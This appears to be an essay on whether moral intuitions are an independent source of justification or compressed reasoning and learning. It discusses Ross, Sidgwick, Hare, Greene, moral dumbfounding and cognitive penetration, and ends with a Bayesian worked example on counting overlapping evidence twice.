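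Prichard has less to offer someone who doubts the step itself. He says that a person who doubts whether they ought to pay their debts should get into a situation that calls for it, or imagine one vividly, and judge again. He compares this to doubting whether 7 × 4 is 28, where the remedy is to do the sum again. But a child who has learned the multiplication table wrongly will get the same wrong answer the second time. Similarly, someone who imagines the footbridge case again will probably recoil again, whether the reaction is an insight or a habit.

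In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore warned readers against treating intuition as "an alternative to reasoning". He was separating a reason why something is true from a reason for believing it. Moore thought it false that pleasure is the only good, and thought nothing further made it false. He denied it because its falsehood was evident to him. So "it seems wrong to me" never explains why pushing the man is wrong, but it can still be a good reason for believing that it is. Moore said it has to be when a proposition is self-evident, because no proof is available. People who offer an intuition as if it were an argument sometimes need reminding of his warning, but it is not a concession to the compression view.

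Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, quotes Moore's later claim that it is self-evident that it is always wrong to knowingly make the world worse than one could have. If five deaths are worse than one and nothing else is at stake, this principle requires the bystander to push the one person to save the five.

### Ross on duties and on judgement

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) tested Moore's principle with a case about a promise. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who has been promised nothing. The other consequences are equally good. Moore's principle requires breaking the promise. Ross did not think it at all self-evident that one should, and he expected readers to agree that only a much larger difference in good would justify breaking it.

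Ross proposed that several kinds of consideration bear on what people ought to do, and he called them prima facie duties. He listed seven: keeping promises, making up for wrongs, returning services, distributing happiness according to merit, doing good, improving oneself and not harming others. A prima facie duty is what a person ought to do unless a more pressing consideration outweighs it. Ross compared it to a force on a body, which tends to move the body in one direction even when other forces carry it elsewhere. A man who breaks an appointment with a friend to help the victims of an accident does the right thing, but his promise still counts, so he feels some compunction and owes his friend amends.

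According to Ross, only the general principles are self-evident, and only to people who are mature enough and have given them enough thought. When duties conflict, a verdict on a particular act is never more than a "considered opinion". No rule fixes how the duties weigh against each other, just as a critic has no rule for judging a poem's overall beauty from its good and bad qualities. Ross says that people take a moral risk whichever way they decide.

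The trolley cases matter less to intuitionism than they seem to. Ross thought that the duty not to harm is generally more binding than the duty to do good, and that people would not in general think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. But he didn't say how much more binding the first duty is, and both trolley cases set the same two duties against each other. His list of duties therefore doesn't explain why most people would pull the lever but not push the man. The difference has to come from how people weigh the duties, which Ross didn't consider self-evident. A compression theorist could accept everything Ross says about the principles and argue that the weighing is a product of experience.

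The principles themselves are harder to explain as compressed reasoning. Ross says that children find that two matches and two more make four, then that the same is true of balls, and by reflecting on such cases come to see that two and two must make four. Similarly, people see that keeping one promise is prima facie right, then that keeping another is, and eventually grasp that this belongs to the nature of a promise. This resembles learning from examples, except that nobody becomes more confident that two and two make four by counting a thousandth set of matches. If Ross is right, examples help people understand the principle but are not evidence for it.

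It is less clear that Ross is right about promises. Anyone who denies that two and two make four has probably misunderstood something, but Moore denied Ross's principle about promises and seems to have understood promises perfectly well. When readers said they did not find the principle evident, Ross could only ask them to reflect again.

### Conclusions of reflection

On Robert Audi's definition, which Bedke quotes, a proposition is self-evident if it is true and adequately understanding it is enough to justify someone in believing it. Someone who believes it on the basis of that understanding also knows it. Self-evident truths need not be obvious. One of Audi's examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, which many people doubt until they think of surrogacy. Self-evident truths can also be provable, although Price called them incapable of proof. On Audi's definition,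 it is enough that a person can be justified in believing them without a proof.

Obvious truths need not be self-evident. Sarah McGrath points out that it is obviously wrong to encourage children to smoke, yet someone could fully understand this claim without being justified in believing it, presumably because they had never heard what smoking does. Audi's moral example avoids this problem. The fact that burning a person with a red-hot poker would cause excruciating pain is a reason not to do it, and he thinks the concept of a moral reason contains this connection. Bedke objects that such accounts treat too many moral disagreements as failures to grasp a concept. Thoughtful people who disagree about ethics usually understand the concepts involved, unlike someone who denies that vixens are female.

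In *Intuition, inference, and rational disagreement in ethics*, Audi (2008) also distinguishes a conclusion of inference from a conclusion of reflection. He defends a moderate intuitionism partly by clarifying inference in this way, and the distinction bears directly on the compression view. Suppose an employer reads a reference for a job applicant. She draws a conclusion of inference if she notices that it never mentions the applicant's work, takes this as evidence, and infers that the writer has doubts. She draws a conclusion of reflection if she reads it twice, thinks about it as a whole, and comes to feel that the praise is strained, without picking out any sentence as a premise. The second conclusion takes time and thought, but on Audi's view it need not be inferential.

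If the distinction holds, the fact that someone thought hard before reaching a moral verdict doesn't show that premises justify it. The critical chapter *Reflections on Reflection in Robert Audi's Moral Intuitionism* asks whether Audi's account of reflection involves inference after all. The employer's case makes this a fair question, because her impression depends on the words of the letter, and she would withdraw it if she learned that she had misread several of them. She also probably relies on having read many other references, and someone who had read none might find the same letter warm. Audi seems right that she isn't arguing from premises, but her judgement may still depend on what she has learned, which is what the compression theorist cares about.

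### Sidgwick's warning and his four tests

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick believed in moral intuitions, but in *The Methods of Ethics* he argued that people are bad at telling them apart from blind impulses, vague preferences, familiar opinions, and conclusions from "rapid and half-unconscious processes of reasoning". He therefore accepted that compressed reasoning exists in ethics, but he thought people mistake it for intuition, whereas a compression theorist thinks intuitions are compressed reasoning.

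Custom produces some of the most convincing imitations of moral intuition. Sidgwick observed that a person brought up in polite society sees what is polite as immediately and clearly as what is right. They realise only on reflection that the customs of that society determine what is polite. He suspected that some of what people call morality also rests on custom, and that they notice this more easily in other people's morality than in their own.

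Sidgwick set four conditions for accepting an apparently self-evident proposition. Its terms must be clear and precise. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection. It must be consistent with everything else one accepts as self-evident. And other competent people must not deny it, unless there is more reason to suspect error in them than in oneself. In *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, Skelton (2010) argues that these conditions screen out error but do not add support. On this reading, disagreement is a reason to doubt a self-evident principle, but widespread agreement is no extra reason to believe it. Hurka remarks that all this checking makes the process far from "immediate". This need not undermine the independent-source view, because checking an intuition for faults is different from deriving it from premises.

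Sidgwick thought that the duty to keep promises had the best chance of passing. Everyone accepts "promises ought to be kept" when they hear it, and some qualifications do not count against it. People readily agree that both parties must have understood the promise in the same sense, that the person who received it can cancel it, and that it cannot override earlier obligations. They accept these qualifications in the same way that people who could never have defined a circle accept the definition once they hear it.

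Sidgwick then asked whether a promise binds if someone obtained it by false statements or by force. He also asked whether it binds if keeping it would now burden the promiser far more than it would benefit the other person, or would even injure that person. He found that conscientious people disagree about these cases, and concluded that the original confidence was due to "inadvertence". People agree to the short rule because it is vague, and nobody finds the precise rule self-evident.

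Hurka replies that Sidgwick tested the wrong kind of rule. Sidgwick thought that if two duties conflict, at least one of them needs qualification. But Ross's principle is only that having promised to do something always counts in favour of doing it, which is consistent with the principle that someone's distress counts in favour of helping them. The man who leaves his friend waiting in order to help at an accident can accept both principles without contradiction.

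| Sidgwick's condition | "Promises ought to be kept" | The rule with all its exceptions | "A promise always counts in favour of keeping it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and precise | No | Yes | In part: it gives no weights, and its borders are vague |
| Self-evident on reflection | Only until someone raises hard cases | No, it is too complicated | Yes, according to Ross |
| Consistent with other principles | No, on Sidgwick's view | Yes | Yes |
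| Free of serious disagreement | Yes, while it stays vague | No | Largely, though strict consequentialists deny it |

Ross's version does much better than the others, but it passes partly because it doesn't say what to do when duties conflict, which is the question people most want answered. Sidgwick's own principles have the same problem. He held it to be self-evident that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, not just at some part of it. Hurka argues that this is intuitive only if it is qualified by "other things equal", a version that Ross could accept and that doesn't lead to consequentialism. Many people reject the unqualified version, which does lead to consequentialism, so it fails Sidgwick's fourth condition. Skelton adds that Sidgwick hardly considered how little agreement there was about his own principles.

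As Hurka points out, Sidgwick also said little about the principle that it is more seriously wrong to harm someone than to fail to help them. This is the principle most relevant to the footbridge case, and many philosophers now regard it as the core of deontology.

### Moral intuitions as stored results

Sidgwick thought that the exceptions people allow to the rule against lying, such as lies to invalids or robbers, commonly came from utilitarian reasoning, "implicit or explicit". Utilitarians are consequentialists who judge results by the happiness they contain. Hurka objects that Sidgwick often moved too quickly from the fact that people take some account of consequences to the conclusion that they consider nothing else. But the suggestion that common morality is utilitarian reasoning in a compact form has long persisted.

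In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare described two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person works out which act, or which general rule, would best satisfy everyone's preferences. An "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias could do this every time. People are slow, ill-informed and inclined to favour themselves, so they do better to train themselves to follow simple rules and to feel strongly about breaking them. Everyday intuitions, which make up the second level, express this training. On this theory, people should be glad to feel horror at pushing someone to his death, because those who lack it will do harm in real life. But the horror is poor evidence that pushing would be wrong in an invented case where it is certain to save five lives.

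Hare's theory explains which intuitions are worth having better than it explains where they came from. Few people have done the critical thinking that would support their rules. They learned the rules from their parents, who mostly learned them the same way, and a rule may survive for centuries without anyone asking whether it serves people well. If nobody ever did the reasoning, the intuition can't be compressed reasoning, and Hare can say at most that good reasoning would have arrived at the same rule.

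Peter Railton's 2014 article *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* explains intuitions by learning rather than reasoning. Railton argues that the emotional system is a flexible way of learning what is valuable or dangerous, rather than a set of crude alarms, and that it keeps adjusting its expectations in response to experience. A driver who feels uneasy before she can name the hazard is using it, and so is a person who senses that a colleague's joke has hurt someone. On this view, intuitions can be better informed than the arguments people give for them. The reaction to the footbridge case may reflect a good deal of knowledge about what sort of person can throw a stranger to his death and how far such a person could be trusted. This compression view supports intuition, and it would justify moral intuitions in much the same way as the neonatal nurses' alarm. The nurses, though, could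 check their alarms against blood tests. Social feedback can mislead, because although people show when they are hurt or angry, the people around a slave-owner mostly gave him feedback that slavery was acceptable.

Fiery Cushman gave a more mechanical account in 2013, borrowing a distinction from research on how animals and machines learn from reward. One way to choose an action is to predict its outcomes and compare them. Another is to store a value for each kind of action, raising or lowering it according to how things turned out before, and then simply to consult the stored value. Stored values are cheap to use but slow to change. Pushing a person has a very bad stored value for almost everyone, because pushing people has led to tears and punishment since childhood. Pulling a lever has no such history. In experiments that Cushman and colleagues published in 2012, people showed a stronger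 bodily stress response when they performed pretend violence, such as firing a fake gun at an experimenter, than when they watched someone else do it, although they knew that nobody would get hurt. The finding fits the idea that an aversion can attach to the action itself and not only to its expected result. (Storing answers to avoid working them out again resembles what computer scientists call amortised inference.)

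If Cushman is right about the footbridge case, our reaction is compressed learning about pushing that leaves out why pushing is usually bad. The stored value is the same whether the push happens on a playground or above a trolley track. We therefore have reason to trust the reaction less in strange cases, but this gives us little reason to ignore it in ordinary ones.

Sydney Levine and her co-authors have proposed a different account of what people are approximating. Their "resource-rational contractualism" starts from the idea that the right arrangement is one that everyone affected would agree to if they could bargain. Real bargaining takes time, and the other people are often absent, so people approximate it. They mostly follow rules from earlier agreements, but sometimes they imagine what the others would accept. Suppose a man can save his absent neighbour's house from a burning shed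 only by breaking down the gate. The rule is to leave other people's property alone, but he can easily guess that the neighbour would agree, so he breaks the gate down. He could not make that exception if he only followed stored rules, and he would make too many exceptions if he only added up benefits. In 2025 Levine and others recommended the same mixture of methods as a guide for AI systems.

The theory accounts well for exceptions that people agree on, but its implications for the footbridge case are less clear. If all six people had to choose a policy before knowing who would be on the bridge, they might well agree to pushing, since it would cut each person's chance of dying from five in six to one in six. If they bargain when everyone's position is known, the large man will refuse, but so will the person on the side track in the switch case. To treat the two cases differently, a contractualist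 has to say more about the terms of the bargain, and will be tempted to choose terms that fit the verdicts they already hold.

Hare takes the reasoning behind intuitions to be about preferences, while Levine takes it to be about agreement. Psychologists might find out which of these best predicts what people say, but they could not thereby establish that either is the right standard. Sidgwick saw this, and in a remark that Skelton quotes, he recalled deciding that the utilitarian method could not be made "coherent and harmonious" without a fundamental intuition. Hare hoped to avoid relying on one by deriving his standard from the logic of words such as "ought", but few philosophers think that logic alone can establish such a standard. A compression theory of everyday moral verdicts can therefore be correct and still need an independent source of justification for the principle used to assess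 them.

### Greene's argument against some deontological intuitions

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene has used experiments to argue that people should trust some intuitive moral judgements less than others.

1. Quick, emotional processes produce characteristically deontological verdicts, such as the one against pushing the man, while slower, deliberate thinking produces most consequentialist ones.
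2. The quick processes respond to whether the agent uses bodily force on the victim.
3. Whether the agent uses bodily force makes no moral difference.
4. So verdicts that depend on those processes in this way deserve less trust.

Greene relies partly on brain scans to support the first premise. Bedke reports that regions associated with emotion were more active in people who gave deontological verdicts, and regions associated with deliberation were more active in people who gave consequentialist ones. People who approved of pushing took longer to answer when they had to do a distracting task at the same time, which suggests that the task interfered with the thinking behind that answer.

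The second premise rests on variations of the footbridge case. In an experiment Greene and colleagues published in 2009, 31% of participants approved of pushing the man off the footbridge by hand. When the bystander could instead use a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor, 63% approved, even though the man dies in the same way to save the same five people.

Greene also argues from unfamiliarity. He compares automatic moral reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for the scenes the manufacturer planned for. Evolution, culture and personal experience have shaped people's reactions to familiar problems, and he thinks it would be a sort of miracle if those reactions were also right about problems that none of these had prepared people for. Hare and Cushman make the same point, but Greene gives a broader account of what shapes the reactions.

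Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the neuroscience contributes nothing to the conclusion. The conclusion depends on the third premise, and brain scans cannot establish that bodily force is morally irrelevant. Philosophers judge that by thinking about it, which means relying on intuition. If they can tell this way that force is irrelevant, they can discount the footbridge verdict without knowing which part of the brain produced it. Bedke similarly argues that any argument of this kind must trust some intuitions to discredit others.

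Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise, but he replies that almost everyone already holds it, and that the science tells them what their verdicts depend on, which they did not know. Similarly, nobody needs a study to know that a defendant's race should not affect a jury's sentences, but the jurors might need one to find out that it did. This seems a good answer to the charge that experiments are useless. But it means that his argument relies mostly on simple comparisons like the one with the trapdoor, which he could have made without brain scans.

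The trapdoor result also limits how much the argument can prove. Removing bodily force doubled approval to 63%, but more than a third of participants still disapproved, and approval in the switch case is usually much higher, so something else separates the trapdoor and switch cases. Deontologists have long held that the man on the bridge is used as a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the person on the side track is merely in its way. If people are responding partly to this difference, Greene would need another argument to show that it is morally irrelevant, which is far more disputed than the irrelevance of bodily force. His argument gives good grounds for being less sure that pushing is worse than using the trapdoor, but only weak grounds for dismissing the view that both are wrong.

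An emotional origin alone would not discredit the verdict either. If Kauppinen is right, a feeling can present an act as unjust, and if Railton is right, it can carry a lot of information. Sidgwick had already pointed out that every belief has causes, so those who attack an intuition because of its causes must show that causes of that kind tend to produce false beliefs. Greene tries to show this by comparing cases, which is more promising than merely claiming that emotion was involved.

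Experiments on wording raise a broader doubt. In a 1996 study by Petrinovich and O'Neill, participants on average slightly disagreed with throwing a switch when the question described it as resulting in one person's death, and slightly agreed when it described the same act as saving five. The order of the cases also affected how strongly people approved. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that any unchecked moral intuition has a large probability of error, and that a belief which survives checking is justified by inference. Bedke finds this too sweeping, because a shift from slight disagreement to slight agreement shows that people are unsure about trolley cases, not that they are unreliable about gratuitous cruelty. Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow deny that checking makes the justification inferential. In their view, someone who finds that the distorting factors are absent removes a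 defeater (a reason to doubt the intuition). The intuition then justifies the belief as it did before, just as a driver who checks that her windscreen is clean still knows about the road by looking at it.

### Moral dumbfounding

Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia to find out what happens when people run out of reasons for a moral judgement. They circulated the study in 2000 but never published it in a journal. In one story, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman cooks and eats a piece of a human body that her laboratory was about to incinerate. For comparison, the students also discussed whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife.

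The interviewer challenged every reason a student gave. If the student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. When discussing the stolen drug, students mostly defended their judgements with arguments. When discussing the taboo stories, they more often dropped one reason after another, said they couldn't explain their judgement, and still maintained that the act was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. In a 2001 article, Haidt took it to support the view that moral judgements usually come from quick feelings, and that people then look for reasons much as a lawyer does for a client.

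Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) doubted that the students lacked reasons. In their own studies, many participants did not believe the act was harmless, even though the story said it was. Others thought incest was wrong whether or not it did harm, which is also a reason. Once the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed either kind of reason, almost nobody who condemned the act remained.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues found a modest effect. In interviews reported in 2017, participants admitted to having no reasons 17% of the time and fell back on bare assertions 9% of the time. In computer versions, 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample selected a statement that the act was wrong but they could not think of a reason. In 2020 the same group argued that Royzman's team had excluded too many people, because participants can easily tick a reason on a list without having based their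 judgement on it. When the group excluded only participants who had both ticked the harm reason and mentioned it unprompted, dumbfounding reappeared. Few participants applied that reason consistently to other cases.

Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much less common than one would expect from its fame. The two groups disagree about basing. Royzman's participants may have had a good reason to condemn Julie and Mark, but McHugh asks whether they condemned them for that reason or picked it up afterwards.

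A judgement can rest on reasons that the person can't state, as the case of the neonatal nurses showed. A student might likewise have learned that sex between siblings tends to damage families, and respond to that without being able to say it. The story's happy ending doesn't make the response foolish, because an act that turns out well can still have been reckless and wrong, as when someone drives home drunk and hits nobody.

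People's inability to give reasons also doesn't help to decide between the two main views, because both would predict it. If Ross is right, people asked to justify a basic moral principle should eventually run out of reasons because the principle doesn't need any. If Cushman is right, they should run out because the stored value of an action doesn't include the reasons for it.

The interviews do give people reason to doubt that the reasons they offer are the ones that moved them. A student who condemns the siblings citing birth defects, and condemns them just as firmly after remembering the contraception, was probably not relying on birth defects. Finding out what does change the verdict would be more informative. If students become more lenient on learning that Julie and Mark grew up apart and didn't know they were related, they are responding to something about families. If no detail makes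 any difference, their judgement is closer to the Müller-Lyer illusion.

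## Whether a judgement's hidden history affects its justification

Students who condemn Julie and Mark without being able to say why may have a good hidden reason or a bad one. On the compression view, this difference affects whether their judgement is justified. On Michael Huemer's version of the independent-source view, it doesn't, as long as they have no reason to doubt the judgement.

### Impressions with a bad history

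Peter Markie imagines an expert gold prospector, who has learned to recognise a nugget on sight, and a novice who badly wants to find one. They look at the same pebble in the novice's pan. It is gold, and it looks like gold to the expert because of training and to the novice because of the wish. Huemer's principle implies that both have some justification for believing that it is gold. Markie thinks wishful thinking can't give the novice's belief the standing that training gives the expert's, and Matthew McGrath (2013) agrees in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Cognitive Penetration*.

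A defender of Huemer can answer that the novice presumably knows he is a novice, and so has a reason to distrust his eyes. But Moretti, who defends Huemer's principle, grants in *Cognitive Penetrability* that some people with tainted impressions have no such reason. Siegel (2011) gives an example in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*. Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. Her belief makes his face look angry to her, and she takes that look as further evidence that he is angry. Siegel compares this to a gossip circle in which Jill tells Jack something, Jack forgets who told him, and he later tells it back to her. It would be silly for Jill to treat his report as much confirmation.

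Siegel, in *The Epistemic Impact of the Etiology of Experience*, argues that such experiences inherit the fault of whatever shaped them. If Jill merely believed that Jack was angry and inferred that he would shout at her, the second belief would be as unjustified as the first. Siegel looks for a difference between beliefs and experiences that would explain why only beliefs pass on faults in this way, and finds none. McGrath (2012), in *Siegel and the impact for epistemological internalism*, replies that an obvious candidate is that a belief with an irrational origin is itself unjustified, while an experience is neither justified nor unjustified. The belief's own lack of justification may be why the beliefs that depend on it are unjustified too. Nobody can test this suggestion on a justified belief with an irrational origin, because there are no such beliefs. So the comparison with belief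 makes Siegel's conclusion plausible but doesn't establish it.

Siegel does not claim that every odd history weakens the support an experience gives. Suppose a drug makes someone hallucinate a jar of mustard in the fridge. The drug isn't a bad reason for anything, so this history is not irrational, and Siegel leaves open whether it weakens the experience's support. Part of the original worry therefore remains. In another of Markie's examples, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, a brain malfunction makes it seem to someone that a walnut tree was planted on April 24, 1914. As in Truetemp's case, no wish or prejudice is involved, yet many people would think this belief at least as bad as the novice's.

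It is also uncertain how often beliefs and wishes change what people literally see. In an experiment by Keith Payne, white Americans who had just seen a picture of a black man's face mistook a tool for a gun more often than those who had just seen a white man's. In an unpublished follow-up that Siegel reports, Payne asked participants after each answer whether they had seen the object, had just known what it was, or had guessed. Those who said they had seen it made no such mistakes, while those whose mistakes fitted the stereotype mostly said they had just known. If their reports are accurate, the prejudice produced something much more like an intuition instead of altering their vision, which makes the problem more pressing for intuitive judgements than for sight.

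### Huemer's reply

Huemer accepts the consequence his critics find absurd. In one example, a fearful woman suspects there is a gun in her refrigerator. When she opens the door, her fear makes a banana look like a gun. Huemer says that if she has no reason to doubt her eyes, she "would be crazy not to think there is a gun."

Huemer then adds to the example a carton of eggs, which she sees normally. She examines both appearances and finds nothing wrong with either. If she believed that the eggs were there but not that the gun was, she could give no reason for treating the two appearances differently, and Huemer concludes that this would be irrational. Since it is reasonable for her to believe the eggs are there, he argues, it must also be reasonable for her to believe the gun is there.

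This is a strong argument about what the woman should think as she stands at the refrigerator, but a weaker one about justification, because a belief can be the only one that makes sense to someone and still be unjustified. McGrath describes a parent who thinks through the other children at a piano studio and concludes that her own child plays best, having failed to think of Maggie, whom she knows to be better. Given what she has in mind, it is hard to see what else she could conclude, but she isn't justified, because she has strong evidence against her conclusion. Moretti answers that Huemer claims only initial justification, which other evidence can defeat, and that the parent does have initial justification. This saves Huemer's principle from the counterexample, but it also means he can't defend the principle just by asking what else the person was supposed to think.

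Huemer and his allies still have to explain why Jill's belief and the novice's seem defective. Chris Tucker first suggested that both beliefs are justified but lack something else that knowledge requires, such as a dependable connection with the facts. Markie replied by imagining that both prospectors live in a computer simulation and have never seen a real pebble. Neither can know that there is gold in the pan, yet the novice's wishful belief still seems worse than the trained prospector's. (The example is equally a problem for simple reliabilism, since both prospectors' beliefs about gold are now regularly false.) Tucker later proposed that the novice is to blame for his impression but justified in trusting it. Matthew Skene suggests that critics confuse assessing a person with assessing her belief, and that Jill is irrational although her belief is rational.

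These proposals work well for people who have tampered with their own evidence. In one of McGrath's examples, Mary writes herself glowing student reviews and later reads them with no idea where they came from. She went about this badly, but it now makes sense for her to think that she teaches well. The novice's fault seems different. Mary's reviews support her conclusion, whereas the novice has only a yellowish pebble, and his wish takes him from there to his conclusion.

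### Seemings that result from something like inference

McGrath thinks the novice is jumping to a conclusion, but from one seeming to another rather than from one belief to another. The pebble seems yellowish to him, and because he wants gold, it then seems to be gold. Moving from the belief that it was yellowish to the belief that it was gold would be a bad inference. This suggests counting a step between seemings as a "quasi-inference" if the same step between the corresponding beliefs would be an inference by the person.

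McGrath then revises Huemer's principle. He calls a seeming receptive if it does not come from a quasi-inference, and holds that receptive seemings justify belief by themselves. A seeming that comes from a quasi-inference can only pass on support, as an inference can, and it passes on none if the step was bad. The novice's impression does not justify belief because a yellowish look is poor evidence of gold for someone who knows so little about it. When a trained birdwatcher sees a pine warbler, the bird's general look may lead by quasi-inference to the impression that it is a pine warbler, and her knowledge makes that a good step. Her belief is justified, but its justification depends on what she has learned.

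Not all hidden processing affects whether a judgement is justified. The visual system uses cues such as the angle between the eyes to judge which of two trees is farther away. McGrath holds that a part of the person does this, rather than the person as a whole, so the person may reasonably trust what they see even if that part reaches its result without enough evidence. He would therefore not count Mill's example of judging distance as inference, however much calculation lies behind it.

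Moretti objects that people don't produce any of their perceptual appearances. It would be odd to say that the expert prospector works out the look of gold from a patch of colour, since her visual system does this for her. If so, there are no quasi-inferences in perception. Moretti makes a similar objection to Siegel's example of someone in a post office queue who suddenly thinks that the clerk is kind. The person is responding to the clerk's tone, expression and way of handling parcels, but can't name any of these cues. Siegel calls this an inference. Moretti says that the clerk simply seems kind to the person, who believes it for that reason.

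The objection has more force against McGrath's account of sight than it would against a similar account of intuition. McGrath allows a quasi-inference to start from a belief, and he thinks this regularly happens with non-perceptual seemings. Gettier's verdict is a natural candidate. It depends on Bertrand's beliefs about Smith, and Bertrand would withdraw it if those beliefs changed, so the step seems to be his own rather than the output of a subsystem unaffected by his beliefs. By McGrath's test, Bertrand's intuition would then justify a belief only to the extent that the beliefs behind it are justified and the step from them is good. This is close to the compression view of such verdicts.

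But the impression that modus ponens is valid may well be receptive, since it has no obvious source in an earlier belief or seeming. McGrath's proposal thus offers a compromise in which the independent-source view is right about some basic intuitions and the compression view is right about most verdicts on cases. Deciding which intuitions belong in which group is hard because, as Peirce argued, people can't reliably tell by introspection.

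### Evidence that nobody remembers

If a bad history can undermine a belief's justification, a good one should be able to support it, even after the believer has forgotten that history. Goldman's "Internalism Exposed" (1999) gives the example of Sally, who once read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science pages of the *New York Times*. She still believes that broccoli is healthy, but has forgotten where she learned it. Suppose instead that she had read it in a disreputable tabloid and forgotten that too. Her belief, her sense of remembering and her confidence in her memory would all be the same. Goldman thinks that her belief is justified in the first case but not in the second. If he is right, the difference must lie in how she acquired the belief.

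This is a problem for any theory on which justification depends only on a person's present state, including the view that Sally's belief is justified by its seeming true, because such a theory has to treat the two Sallys alike. *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* argues that a closer account of what it takes to retain a belief successfully may solve the problem for these theories. Another solution is to accept that the past matters. Barnett (2022), in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, points out that common reasons for tying justification to factors inside the person allow those factors to include past mental states.

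Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people can reasonably keep a belief without keeping track of their reasons for it, because a record of every reason would clutter their minds. In his example, Karen concludes from her aptitude test results that a history course in which she did well must have been easy. She later learns that the results were wrong. If she no longer remembers that they were her reason for thinking the course was easy, Harman allows her to go on thinking so. She has to give up the belief once she believes that her reasons for it were no good.

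Harman and Goldman may be answering different questions. McGrath, in *The justification of memory beliefs*, distinguishes a belief's historical justification from a person's justification for retaining it. Both Sallys may be justified in keeping their belief about broccoli, since neither has reason to drop it, but only the first Sally's belief has a good history. The distinction also helps with the gun in the refrigerator, where Huemer is persuasive about what the woman should believe with nothing else to go on and Siegel is persuasive about how well founded her belief is.

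Some compressed judgements are much like Sally's memory. A learner who follows Descartes's advice and rehearses a deduction may remember the conclusion but forget the steps. If the steps were sound, they still seem to support her belief. If one was wrong, she is like the Sally who read the tabloid.

The comparison with memory fits other intuitions less well, because memory preserves a belief the person already held. The neonatal nurse had no earlier belief about *this* infant, and Bertrand had none about Smith. They had instead retained an ability to judge new cases. If they acquired that ability without ever having justified beliefs about how to judge such cases, memory has no earlier justification to preserve, and reliabilism explains their case better than forgotten premises do.

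### Counting the same evidence twice

An intuition's hidden history also affects how much it should add to an argument that someone already has. Siegel's circle of gossip is the simplest case, in which one piece of evidence is mistaken for two. Usually the evidence behind the intuition and the argument overlaps only partly, and then it helps to use numbers.

Suppose there are 300 pebbles, half of them gold and half pyrite, or fool's gold. Before any test, the odds that a pebble is gold are 1 to 1. A written checklist represents the argument. It passes 120 of the 150 gold pebbles (80%) and 30 of the 150 pyrite ones (20%). Gold pebbles are therefore four times as likely to pass as pyrite ones, so the *likelihood ratio* of a pass is 4. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 4 to 1 that a pebble that passes is gold, which matches the count, since 120 of the 150 pebbles that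 pass (80%) are gold.

An experienced prospector also glances at every pebble. To her, 90 of the 150 gold pebbles (60%) look like gold, and so do 30 of the 150 pyrite ones (20%), so her impression has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a pebble passes the checklist and also looks like gold to her, the odds that it is gold depend on what her impression responds to, so multiplying 4 by 3 may give the wrong answer.

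| What her impression responds to | Gold pebbles that pass and look like gold | Pyrite pebbles that pass and look like gold | Odds of gold | Chance of gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only things unrelated to the checklist | 72 | 6 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Only what is on the checklist | 88 | 22 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Some things on it and some that are not | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

In the first row, the checklist and the impression are *conditionally independent*. Once we know what a pebble is made of, knowing that it passed the checklist doesn't help us predict whether it will look like gold to her. She therefore picks out the usual 60% of the 120 gold pebbles that passed, which is 72, and the usual 20% of the 30 pyrite ones, which is 6. The ratio of gold to pyrite is then 12 to 1, so multiplying 4 by 3 gives the right answer here.

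In the second row she has used the checklist for so long that she now sees its result at a glance, with a few slips. Of the pebbles that pass, 11 in 15 look like gold to her, whether they are gold (88 of 120) or pyrite (22 of 30). Another 2 gold and 8 pyrite pebbles look like gold to her although they fail, which brings her totals to the same 90 and 30 as before. Because her impression is equally common for gold and pyrite among pebbles that pass, its likelihood ratio there is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Anyone who multiplied those odds by 3 would be 92% confident that a passing pebble that looks like gold to her is gold, although one in five is pyrite.

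In the third row, she has absorbed the checklist but also notices things it leaves out, perhaps the way a pebble catches the light. Of the pebbles that pass the checklist, two-thirds of the gold ones and one-third of the pyrite ones look like gold to her. Her impression therefore still has a likelihood ratio of 2 once the checklist result is known, and when a pebble looks like gold to her, the odds that it is gold rise from 4:1 to 8:1.

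The general rule is to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the argument, and then by the ratio that the intuition has *among cases where the argument already applies*. Write H for the hypothesis, A for the argument's evidence and I for the intuition:

P(H | A, I) / P(not-H | A, I) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(A | H) / P(A | not-H)] × [P(I | H, A) / P(I | not-H, A)]

This follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of H given both pieces of evidence is P(H) × P(A | H) × P(I | H, A), divided by the probability of getting both. The formula for not-H has the same divisor, so it cancels when we divide the first formula by the second. In the result, only the last factor, P(I | H, A) / P(I | not-H, A), depends on the overlap. It is 1 when the intuition merely repeats the argument, and it equals the intuition's own ratio when the two are conditionally independent. It can also be larger than that,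 for instance if the checklist would have caught nearly all the pyrite that fools the prospector.

Her overall record is the same in all three rows, so it can't show which row describes her. To find out, someone would have to take only the pebbles that pass the checklist and see whether the ones that look like gold to her are gold more often than the rest.

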